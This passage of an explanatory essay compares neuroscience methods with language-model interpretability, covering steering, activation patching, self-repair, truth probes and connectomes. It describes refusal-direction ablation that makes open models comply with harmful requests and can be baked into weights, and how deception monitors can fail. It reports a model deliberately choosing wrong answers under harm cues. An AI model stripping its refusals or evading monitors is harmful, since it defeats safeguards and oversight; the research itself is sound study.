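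They first fitted each neuron separately, and succeeded for 184 of 216. Although the neurons' average responses looked very different, their landscapes were nearly the same, with correlations averaging 0.86 in one monkey and 0.88 in the other. Each landscape sloped steadily towards the correct choice and had a barrier on the way to the wrong one. On easy trials the slope was steeper and the barrier higher, consistent with the monkeys' faster and more accurate answers. The match with speed is only partly independent evidence, because the fit used each trial's spikes up to the moment of the response. When they fitted many neurons together, one shared variable described the population and predicted the monkeys' choices.

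The result combines a single-unit account with a population account. Each neuron has a describable role, but what it is tuned to exists only as a state of the population. The result also shows a limit of linear methods such as PCA, which overestimate the number of underlying variables when population activity follows a curve. For example, if three neurons fire in proportion to x, x² and x³, a single variable moves the population along a curve through three dimensions, and PCA gives three components.

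### Belief manifolds in a language model

Language models also represent some quantities along curves. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, and Anthropic researchers later found a curved representation of the number of characters in a line of text. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether the curvature matters when someone tries to change a model's behavior.

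Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, its predictions for the next number resembled that bell curve. The researchers treat this prediction as the model's belief about the source. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's average activations formed a curve, the belief manifold. Changing the standard deviation instead gave a second curve.

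Steering usually adds a multiple of one fixed direction, such as the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. Going halfway from 300 to 700 should move the model's estimate to 500, but it also takes the activations off the curve, because they move in a straight line. On a quarter circle of radius 10, for example, the midpoint of the straight line between the two ends is only 7.1 from the centre. When Sarfati and colleagues steered this way, the predicted mean reached 500 but the predictions became much more spread out. When they followed the curve, the mean moved and the spread stayed close to 100. A related method that follows the directions of probes, rather than the activations, worked only for means between about 300 and 500.

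The curve had an advantage because Sarfati and colleagues built it from the average activations for the means in between, while the straight line used only the two ends. A harder test would leave out some means when drawing the curve and then steer to them. They also compared the two at the last layer, where the model only has to convert its state into probabilities, so the result reveals little about how later computation would react. Broad predictions can also arise naturally in the model. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, its predictions widened for about 300 tokens before narrowing again.

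Someone reproduced the experiment and confirmed the steering result, which is a good reason to distrust straight-line steering where a quantity varies continuously. Nobody knows whether a model's belief that it is being tested, or its intention to deceive, lies on a curve that could be mapped this way. A mean of 500, by contrast, has an exact definition, and researchers can produce as many examples of it as they like.

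### Truth directions that turn between layers

Rotation also appears in language models, across layers rather than over time. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at every layer. The directions of these differences were nearly the same in the early layers, diverged from around layer 9, and were almost opposite in the late layers.

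The experiment avoids several mistakes familiar from neuroscience. Yang and colleagues measured the angle in the full space rather than in a two-dimensional plot, and repeated the measurement with 156 ways of telling the model to lie. Independent random changes at each layer can't explain why the directions ended up opposite, because such changes would tend to make them perpendicular. The same turn occurred when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, so the turn is not specific to deception.

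A simpler process could still produce it. Let t be a direction for whether the statement is true and a a perpendicular direction for the answer the model is about to give, both of length 1. Under honest instructions the difference between true and false statements is αt + βa. When the model lies, the answers swap and the difference becomes αt − βa. The cosine of the angle between them is

(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

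This quantity is 1 in an early layer where β is zero, 0 where α and β are equal, and −0.8 where α is 1 and β is 3. Two fixed directions that change in strength therefore reproduce the whole turn. The results for false answers that the model gave from ignorance fit this account less well. Those answers should also reverse the answer direction, but Yang and colleagues found a weaker, curved separation.

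They also copied the activations of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. This both changed the answers and produced the rotation, while copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation share a cause, but don't claim that one produces the other. The choice of layer matters a great deal for a monitor. A truth probe trained on honest answers in a late layer would probably agree with the model's lies, because the direction there tracks the answer more than the facts.

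### Features that change and subspaces that recur

Sparse autoencoders give another compressed description of activity, and researchers can test it by training the autoencoder again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the runs shared 30% of their features.

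The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2. The larger dictionaries contained some features that the smaller ones had missed, but also some that combined existing features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each coloured shape, so that only one is active at a time, and training rewards having fewer active features. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives the one correct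 list of features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46°. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to around 8%. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

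Together, the unstable features spanned a similar subspace in every run. Any two perpendicular arrows in a plane describe its points equally well, so two runs can find the same plane but different arrows. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

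The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is large, however, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any direction's squared length on average, so the agreement between runs is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. If a monitor relies on one unstable feature, that feature might have no counterpart after the developer retrains the autoencoder. Monitoring the whole subspace would be more durable, but it would mix together everything the subspace contains.

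### Controls for pictures of language models

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control similar to the dead salmon study in fMRI. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score well, but very few of the features recurred between runs. Recurrence therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, which readable labels may fail to do.

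Neither the work on belief manifolds nor the work on turning truth directions tests its results against surrogate data, as Elsayed and Cunningham did, and both would benefit from doing so. Activations that change smoothly with any quantity will tend to form an arc under PCA, so the arc in Llama 3.2 is weaker evidence than the steering results. The problem is especially serious for paths across layers, because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. If those outputs were unrelated, the sum would be a random walk, and PCA would still show a smooth path through the layers.

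Correct predictions on new cases are less likely to arise by chance. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on paths through a model's layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time on new statements, where guessing would give 33%, and 77% of the time when the instructions were also new. Accuracy fell to 68% on a model playing roles, such as a salesperson with an incentive to exaggerate, without being told to lie. That result makes the method a useful lead, but the accuracy is far too low for flagging lies in ordinary use.

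## Silencing, stimulating and editing parts of the network

Since a network can hold information that it doesn't use, researchers can't tell from recordings alone whether a behaviour depends on the activity that accompanies it. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) gives an example from vision. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to small differences between the two eyes' images even when experimenters swap light and dark in one image, although people then see no coherent depth. To find out what a behaviour depends on, researchers have to change the activity by silencing part of the network, stimulating it, or copying in activity from another occasion.

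Interventions can also mislead. Removing a radio's fuse silences it, but the fuse doesn't produce the sound. Similarly, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found that disabling certain transistors in a simulated microprocessor stopped only one video game from running, though no transistor's function is to run that game. The effect of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the network reacts, and the change may put the network into a state it never enters by itself.

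### Stimulating cells that respond to motion

One of neuroscience's clearest successes came from experiments in which monkeys reported which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Neighbouring neurons in the motion area MT prefer the same direction, so an electrode can excite a small group with a shared preference. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, first compared the sensitivity of 60 single neurons with that of the monkeys. For 76% of the neurons, the weakest motion the cell could reliably signal was within a factor of two of the weakest the monkey could report. This showed that the cells carried enough information for the task, but not that the monkey used it.

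The team then passed a tiny current into MT on a random half of the trials while the monkey watched the dots. If the monkey relied on the stimulated cells, it should report their preferred direction more often, whereas a general disturbance would only make it less accurate.

They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the judgements at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it shifted them towards the cells' preferred direction. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, at least 29 of the 30 would go towards the preferred direction about once in 35 million tries. In one example, the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots drift together, and in another, an extra 20.1%. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the cells preferred opposite directions, the current shifted the judgements in opposite directions. Stimulating cells that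 responded to a different part of the visual field had little or no effect.

Descriptions of single neurons therefore predicted which way the behaviour would change at nearly every site where it changed. They didn't predict the size of the change or explain why the other 32 sites showed no clear effect. The current excited many cells at once and may have spread through their connections, so the experiment doesn't show that any one neuron matters.

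### Silencing the area that tracks the decision

In the standard circuit account of this task, neurons in the parietal area LIP add up the evidence from MT until it reaches a threshold. To test this account, Katz, Yates and colleagues silenced each area with a drug (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016).

Katz and colleagues' recordings suggested that LIP was closer to the decision than MT. They measured how well a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the motion was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. But silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, and sensitivity returned when the dots were moved to an unaffected part of the visual field. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which the researchers couldn't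 distinguish from no change.

Electrodes confirmed that the drug had silenced the cells, and when the monkeys could freely choose between two targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. So a model that had predicted the animals' choices and reaction times failed when the cells it relied on were silenced. This is a real example of van Bree's speedometer needle, which predicts a car's speed without moving the car.

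However, Hanks (2006) had found that stimulating LIP changed both the monkeys' decisions and how long they took. Katz and colleagues replied that electrical stimulation can spread to connected areas. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) later offered another explanation for the conflict in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They mapped LIP in four monkeys, silenced about one and a half times as much of it, and followed the effect from trial to trial.

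In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly about 60% of the time when that target was the right answer and 80 to 100% of the time when the other one was. The bias mostly disappeared within 500 trials, although the neurons stayed silent. In the three monkeys that received the same kind of drug as in the earlier study, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. An average over a long session could miss this early bias. If a bias of 20 percentage points lasted for the first 200 of 1,000 trials and then disappeared, the average would be only 4 points.

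Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a part can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. Their experiment doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. The two teams also used different displays. Still, a null result from silencing is clearly weaker evidence than it seemed in 2016.

### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

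Silencing can also make an area look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues studied skills that survive the permanent loss of a brain area. Rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, can still do so after losing the relevant part of the motor cortex. But when the researchers briefly silenced a much smaller part of it in five trained rats, they performed far worse. The researchers later destroyed the area in the rat that had received the weakest dose of the silencing drug, and ten days later that rat performed as well as before.

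The zebra finch result comes from the same study, and the researchers could trace its cause in the birds. The region they silenced, called Nif, sends excitation to HVC, which is essential for song. After losing Nif, the birds at first sounded much like birds that have lost HVC. Recordings showed that HVC's activity dropped sharply after the loss of Nif, then recovered along with the song. Practice can't explain the recovery, because birds that didn't sing for two days after losing Nif sang normally as soon as they resumed.

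Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent changes to the brain had different effects, since the brain operates on several time scales (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

Deleting a unit from a language model can have a similar side effect. Suppose a unit's activation averages 5 and always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Later layers have adapted to this nearly constant input during training. Setting the unit to zero moves it 50 times further from its average than it ever moves naturally. The model may fail badly even if the unit's small variations carry no useful information. To reduce this problem, researchers often replace the activation with its average or with its value on another input. A model with fixed weights can't recalibrate over several days as HVC did, so waiting won't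 separate the side effect from the unit's own role.

### Two hemispheres that hold the same plan

Researchers sometimes have to silence several parts of a network together. Mice, for example, can remember a planned movement after one hemisphere is silenced. In the task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks to the left or right. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found that after one-sided silencing the network specifically restored the activity patterns that drive the coming movement. They also cut the fibres that join the hemispheres, and each side could then maintain its planning activity alone.

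This circuit result depended on a population measurement. Without tracking the joint activity, the team would have seen only that the mouse still licked correctly, as one would also expect if the silenced area had no role in planning.

### Activity patterns that animals can learn to produce

Brain-computer interfaces let experimenters intervene without altering the neurons. They change the rule that turns neural activity into cursor movements, then observe which new activity patterns the animal can learn. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, distinguish changes within the manifold, which move the activity along its usual dimensions, from changes outside it, which require patterns the circuit doesn't naturally produce.

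Suppose the firing rates of two neurons always rise and fall together, and the cursor moves right when both rise. If the experimenter reverses the rule so that the cursor moves left, the animal only has to use its existing activity patterns differently. But if the cursor follows the difference between the two rates, the animal has to make one rate rise while the other falls, which it never normally does.

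In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues made both kinds of change for monkeys controlling a cursor with their motor cortex. The monkeys' usual activity lay in a manifold of about ten dimensions. They regained good control within hours when the new rule used patterns within this manifold, but learned much less when it required patterns outside it. The population account had correctly predicted which new tasks would be hard. However, Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn to produce new patterns if they trained for many days.

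In 2025 Oby and colleagues tested the order of the patterns as well. The population's activity followed one path when the cursor moved from one target to another and a different path on the way back. The researchers showed the monkeys this activity as a moving cursor and rewarded them for altering the path, including running it in reverse, but the monkeys couldn't do it. This is much better evidence for real dynamics in the motor cortex than a rotation in a plot, because an artefact of PCA wouldn't stop an animal from earning a reward. But it doesn't show which connections produce the order, or how much feedback from the rest of the body contributes.

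### Pushing activity along a line attractor

If a network has a line attractor, like the one Valerio Mante's team found in an artificial network, a push along the line should last and a push off it should fade. Testing this in an animal requires stimulating the right cells without exciting their neighbours. Amit Vinograd and colleagues did this in 2024 in the hypothalamus of male mice, where earlier recordings had suggested that an approximate line attractor stores the intensity of an aggressive state.

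The mice were held still while they watched other mice fight. The researchers fitted a model to their neural activity, identified neurons that contributed to the line attractor, and stimulated small groups of them with focused light. Repeated pulses added up and moved the activity along the line, and it stayed at its new position. When they stimulated neurons associated with another dimension, the activity quickly returned to the line.

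They then stimulated cells one at a time and found that the attractor neurons influenced one another selectively. These connections were stronger in mice whose attractors were more stable. The experiment supports both a population account (activity persists along a particular line) and a partial circuit account (these cells help one another keep firing). It measured activity in mice that couldn't move freely, so it is weaker evidence of how much such stimulation would change a real fight.

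### Activation patching

Language models are far easier to manipulate, because researchers can set any activation to any value. Activation patching takes that value from another run of the model. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save its activations. The model predicts "Mary".
2. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and run the model again. It now predicts "John".
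3. Run the changed sentence once more, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one word, with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves back towards "Mary".

The usual measure is s, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", before it converts scores into probabilities:

recovery = (s_patched − s_changed) / (s_original − s_changed)

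If s is 3 for the original sentence, −3 for the changed one and 1.5 after patching, the recovery is 4.5 / 6, or 75%.

In a study of this task first released in 2022, Wang and colleagues patched the connection between two components instead of a component's whole output. The circuit they identified in GPT-2 small contains 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to make the last group, the name movers, attend less to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The score s averaged 3.56 in the full model, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". When they replaced all activity outside the circuit with averages, 87% of that score remained.

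The 87% is an average over many sentences, so the circuit may still fail on some of them. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that such scores also depend considerably on how the experimenter replaces the rest of the model.

Results can also depend on which run receives the patch, as Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda explained the same year. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", as either hemisphere is enough to hold the mouse's plan. Copying one head's output from the original run into the changed run restores "Mary", so the head looks important. Copying its output from the changed run into the original run does nothing, because the other head still works, so the head looks irrelevant. If the model needs both heads, the results swap. Testing the heads in pairs would resolve this, but 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and a current model has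 many more heads.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy. When they switched off the name movers, s fell by only about 5%, because heads that had contributed little before, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. This compensation occurs even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and might have explained it.

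Part of the effect comes from the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before converting it into word scores. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), where the first number raises the score for "Mary" and the second is unrelated. Its length is 5, so after rescaling the first number is 0.6. Switching off a head that contributes 1 to the first number changes the stream to (2, 4), which has a length of about 4.47, and the rescaled value becomes 0.45. If the length had stayed at 5, the value would have been 0.40. The rescaling has undone about a quarter of the drop, even though no other component has changed what it does.

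In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that this rescaling can restore up to 30% of a silenced head's direct effect. They traced another part of the repair to small groups of MLP units. Jeurissen's monkeys needed hundreds of trials to compensate for a silenced LIP, but a language model compensates within a single run, without learning.

Self-repair makes a negative result hard to interpret in a safety audit. If auditors switch off a component and the model keeps deceiving its users, that component may still have been producing the deception before they switched it off.

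### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Researchers can patch a single direction instead of a whole component to test whether the model stores a particular variable in that direction. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how such a test can go wrong.

Suppose an activation has two parts, (a, b). Part a is 1 when Mary's name comes first and −1 when John's does, but no later layer uses it. Part b would affect the output, but it is always 0 on real text. The order of the names therefore doesn't affect the output through this activation. Now suppose we patch only the direction (1, 1), copying its value from a sentence with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0). This adds (1, 1) to the second activation, giving (0, 1). Part b is now active, so the output changes with the order of the names, as if the model used this direction to represent the order.

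Replacing the whole activation would have exposed the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which has no effect since b stays at 0. A larger effect from patching one direction than from patching the whole activation is therefore a warning sign. In Shenoy and Kao's terms, the point (0, 1) is outside the manifold, because real text only produces (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

Makelov and colleagues found directions with this problem in GPT-2's MLP layers, on the same name-completion task. They also used the known circuit to choose where to look, and found a direction there that did seem to carry the information.

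In a reply published in early 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that even sensible, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how his team had trained and tested its directions. The disagreement matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model does when nobody is patching it, but less to someone who only wants to control the model, because the diagonal patch does change the output.

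### Steering and the refusal direction

The most widely discussed steering result concerns refusal. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each one they computed the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction r. They could then remove the direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

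With r removed, the models complied with most harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. When the researchers added r instead, the models refused harmless requests. Anyone who has a model's weights can make the removal permanent, without further training, by editing them so that no component can write along r. This is a serious problem for a developer that publishes a model's weights and relies on its refusals. Even with r removed, Llama 2 models resisted many requests when their standard system prompt was present.

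The paper's title describes refusal as "mediated by a single direction". In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for others. They found several directions that control refusal, as well as cones in which any mixture of a few directions does so. They also found that two directions at right angles needn't be independent, because removing one in an early layer can change how strongly the other appears later. Controlling a behaviour through one direction therefore doesn't show that it is the only one. Having several directions favours attackers because a defender has to protect all of them to stop an attacker who needs only one.

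Many of the entries in a steering vector also seem to be unnecessary. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, found that they could set 90 to 99% of the entries in a refusal vector to zero and keep most of its effect. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, the largest tenth account for about 44% of its squared length, so the 90% figure is less surprising than it sounds. The largest hundredth account for only about 8%, so the 99% figure is better evidence that a small set of entries produces most of the effect. They also found that vectors made by different methods shared some of their important entries.

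### A circuit for withholding answers

A study from Anthropic shows what a circuit account can add to steering. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, and consistently choosing the wrong answer would give close to zero.

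The researchers considered three explanations and ruled out two, which left interference with what the attention heads attended to. The model had not lost track of which answer was true, because a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right answer in 93% of cases. A later layer had not simply reversed a correct choice by the heads either, because the heads themselves often attended to the wrong answer.

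A head decides how much attention to pay to an earlier word by comparing features at the current position (the query) with features at that word (the key). The score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢⱼ qᵢ Mᵢⱼ kⱼ

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the strengths of the features and Mᵢⱼ says how the head treats that pair. Normally a query feature for "an answer is needed" combines with the "correct answer" feature to raise the score. Under harm pressure, a query feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" combines with features for harmful content to lower it. Suppose the first pair contributes +4 to the correct answer and the second contributes −5, because that answer would help the user do harm. The total is −1. If the wrong answer looks only slightly harmful and scores −0.5, the head attends to it instead.

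The measured weight for the second pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. This is weak evidence on its own, because a large set of features contains many pairs that extreme. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, which is stronger evidence. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, as we would expect if the explanation is correct.

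If harmful content on the correct answer drives the effect, suppressing the harm feature there should also restore accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Making the wrong answer look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that several features across many layers may contribute to judging harm. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the activity that their features don't capture, so the diagram is incomplete.

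Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, arguing that researchers should say what operation a component performs and then predict which later quantities will change and which will stay the same. The claim about the refusal direction was much simpler, namely that moving along it changes whether a model refuses. That claim gave no reason to expect the model to keep track of the right answer while its attention heads selected the wrong one.

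### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A safety guarantee depends most on whether an intervention's results generalize to inputs researchers haven't tried. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for many concepts and found that the effect varied greatly from one input to the next. For some concepts, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on a substantial share of inputs. The vectors often worked on new prompts, but several failed after reasonable changes in wording. A good average effect is therefore weak evidence that a vector will work in any particular conversation.

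Circuits have produced more specific predictions, with mixed results. Small changes in syntax can break the "Mary and John" circuit, but in 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that it also worked on some sentences where the explanation of how it works predicted failure. In these sentences both names occur twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary was tired, and John gave a bag to". The circuit was thought to suppress the repeated name, a rule that can't choose between two repeated names. GPT-2 still answered correctly, using the same heads plus some extra connections. The original researchers had found the right parts, but their account of what those parts did was too simple.

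Jack Merullo and colleagues, also in 2024, used the circuit from the name task to diagnose and correct errors in a different task. A larger GPT-2 model often made mistakes when asked for the colour of one object in a list. About 78% of the heads it used were the same as in the name task, but some that suppress wrong names weren't doing the equivalent job for colours. The researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do with names, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

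Goel and colleagues tried a more modest version of the same transfer. They looked for other features that interact with "refuse and redirect" in the answer-selecting heads, and found one for users listing medical symptoms, when the model usually declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a legitimate template. These cases suggest that the mechanism isn't specific to multiple-choice questions, but they don't yet provide an accuracy figure for new inputs. The 93% comes from the same questions that led the researchers to the feature.

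Knowing a model's connections can also improve steering. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner use a feature's links to later parts of the model to predict whether steering with that feature will work.

Few studies compare the population and circuit levels on the same test. MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests how well methods find where a model stores a known variable, by checking whether changing the activity there alters the output as predicted. Directions trained for this purpose did best, while sparse-autoencoder features did no better than single entries of the model's internal vectors. This favours population accounts for locating a variable, but MIB scores circuits on a separate task, so it doesn't rank population accounts against circuit accounts.

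The most direct evidence comes from Jing Huang and colleagues, also in 2025, who tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly, including on inputs unlike those they had used to build the predictor. Predictors based on variables with a confirmed causal role did better on unfamiliar inputs than predictors based on activity regardless of its role. The variables were directions in state space, so they belonged to a population account, but the researchers had used interventions to show that the model computed with them. For prediction, confirming the causal role may matter more than whether the explanation is about a population or a circuit. The researchers could confirm it because the tasks, such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts, have intermediate steps that someone can write down beforehand, but nobody has such a list for a model that decides to deceive its user.

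## Systems whose wiring or workings are fully known

An intervention tests a part that someone has already thought to look for, while a complete map would show every part of a network. Researchers can check how much such a map would leave unexplained by studying a few small nervous systems, a microprocessor, and artificial networks simple enough to work out in full.

### The worm's wiring diagram

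The hermaphrodite form of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published almost all of its connectome, or wiring diagram, which they had traced through thousands of electron-microscope images of thin slices of the worm. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells.

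The diagram was useful for planning experiments. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used a draft in 1985 to choose which neurons to destroy with a laser, and worked out how the worm backs away from a touch. But nobody could calculate the worm's behaviour from the diagram, because it didn't show how strong the synapses were, whether most of them excite or inhibit, or how each neuron responds to its input. It also had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that earlier researchers had filled in part of the nerve cord by assuming that the neurons they had traced were typical of others.

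Decades later, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) carried out the most direct test of the wiring in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of the possible pairs among the 188 neurons in the head. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy.

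One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, molecules that can reach cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Randi and colleagues used mutant worms to show that these signals contributed to the mismatch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, based on which neurons make which peptides and which receptors the peptides bind to. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that researchers had hardly studied. *Learning dynamic representations of the functional connectome in neurobiological networks* adds that the connections in use at any moment depend on the animal's chemical state, so a single wiring diagram can support several working circuits.

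Matching measured signals is also a stricter test of a model than imitating the worm's movements. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* simulated activity on the synaptic wiring and found groups of neurons that differed from those in Randi's data, though the simulation and the data didn't cover exactly the same neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulated Randi's experiment on a core set of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling, stimulating one model neuron at a time.

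### Different settings that give the same rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters, controls stomach muscles. Neuroscientists have known its wiring for decades. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order roughly once a second.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of seven synapses. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range of real recordings, but their settings often differed widely from one another. The same synapse could be strong in one version and weak in another that produced almost the same output.

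Real animals vary in a similar way. In 2006 David Schulz and colleagues found that some electrical currents in the same identified neuron were two to four times as strong in one crab as in another. An average across many animals may therefore not describe any of them. Suppose the rhythm requires the product of two current strengths to be 9. Animals with strengths of (1, 9) and (9, 1) would both produce it, but an animal with their average strengths, (5, 5), would not, because the product would be 25.

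Stress can reveal the hidden differences. Lamont Tang and colleagues reported in 2012 that the rhythm in crab ganglia kept its timing between 7 and 23°C. At higher temperatures the timing varied much more between animals, and in extreme conditions the rhythm broke down. Two AI models that pass the same tests could likewise use different internal settings and fail in different ways on unusual inputs.

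### Models built on the fly's wiring

In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Models built on fly wiring have predicted neural responses much better than the worm's wiring diagram did at first, but their builders had to add information to the wiring.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the pathways that detect motion, with tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types. The wiring fixed which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. The researchers trained the remaining 734 parameters, such as the strength of a single synapse between two cell types, until the network could estimate motion in videos. Although they did not fit the model to recordings from flies, its neurons, including those that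 prefer one direction of motion, responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. In addition to the wiring, the model required the assumption that this part of the brain detects motion.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) takes a simpler approach to nearly the whole brain, and needs no training. The voltage v of each model neuron follows

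τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + g

where v₀ is its resting voltage, g is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly it responds. The neuron fires when v reaches a threshold. Each spike changes the input of a target neuron in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and one constant sets the strength of a synapse for the whole brain. Whether the effect is positive or negative comes from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter.

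When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts. They tested the model's predictions in real flies, and about 90% matched the results. But no neuron in the model is active without input, and none releases neuropeptides. The model may predict feeding well because that response is a fast reflex, which leaves little time for slower chemical signals to affect it.

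The review *Connectomes* cautions that such a simulation duplicates a brain's connections but not a living brain, since its builders have to assume how the neurons behave and it represents only one brain state. It also says these models can only make predictions about populations of neurons, because they treat each neuron as a point and ignore its branches. That seems too strict for the feeding circuit, where experiments confirmed the model's predictions about particular neurons, but it's a fair warning about exact firing rates.

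The same wiring can also suggest opposite conclusions. Studies that treat the connectome as a graph find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead assumes that each neuron adds up its inputs linearly, and finds that the activity then divides into small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another. Only experiments that disturb the neurons can show which conclusion is right. For some circuits, such as the ring of cells that tracks the fly's heading, researchers already had a theory of what the wiring should do.

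### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

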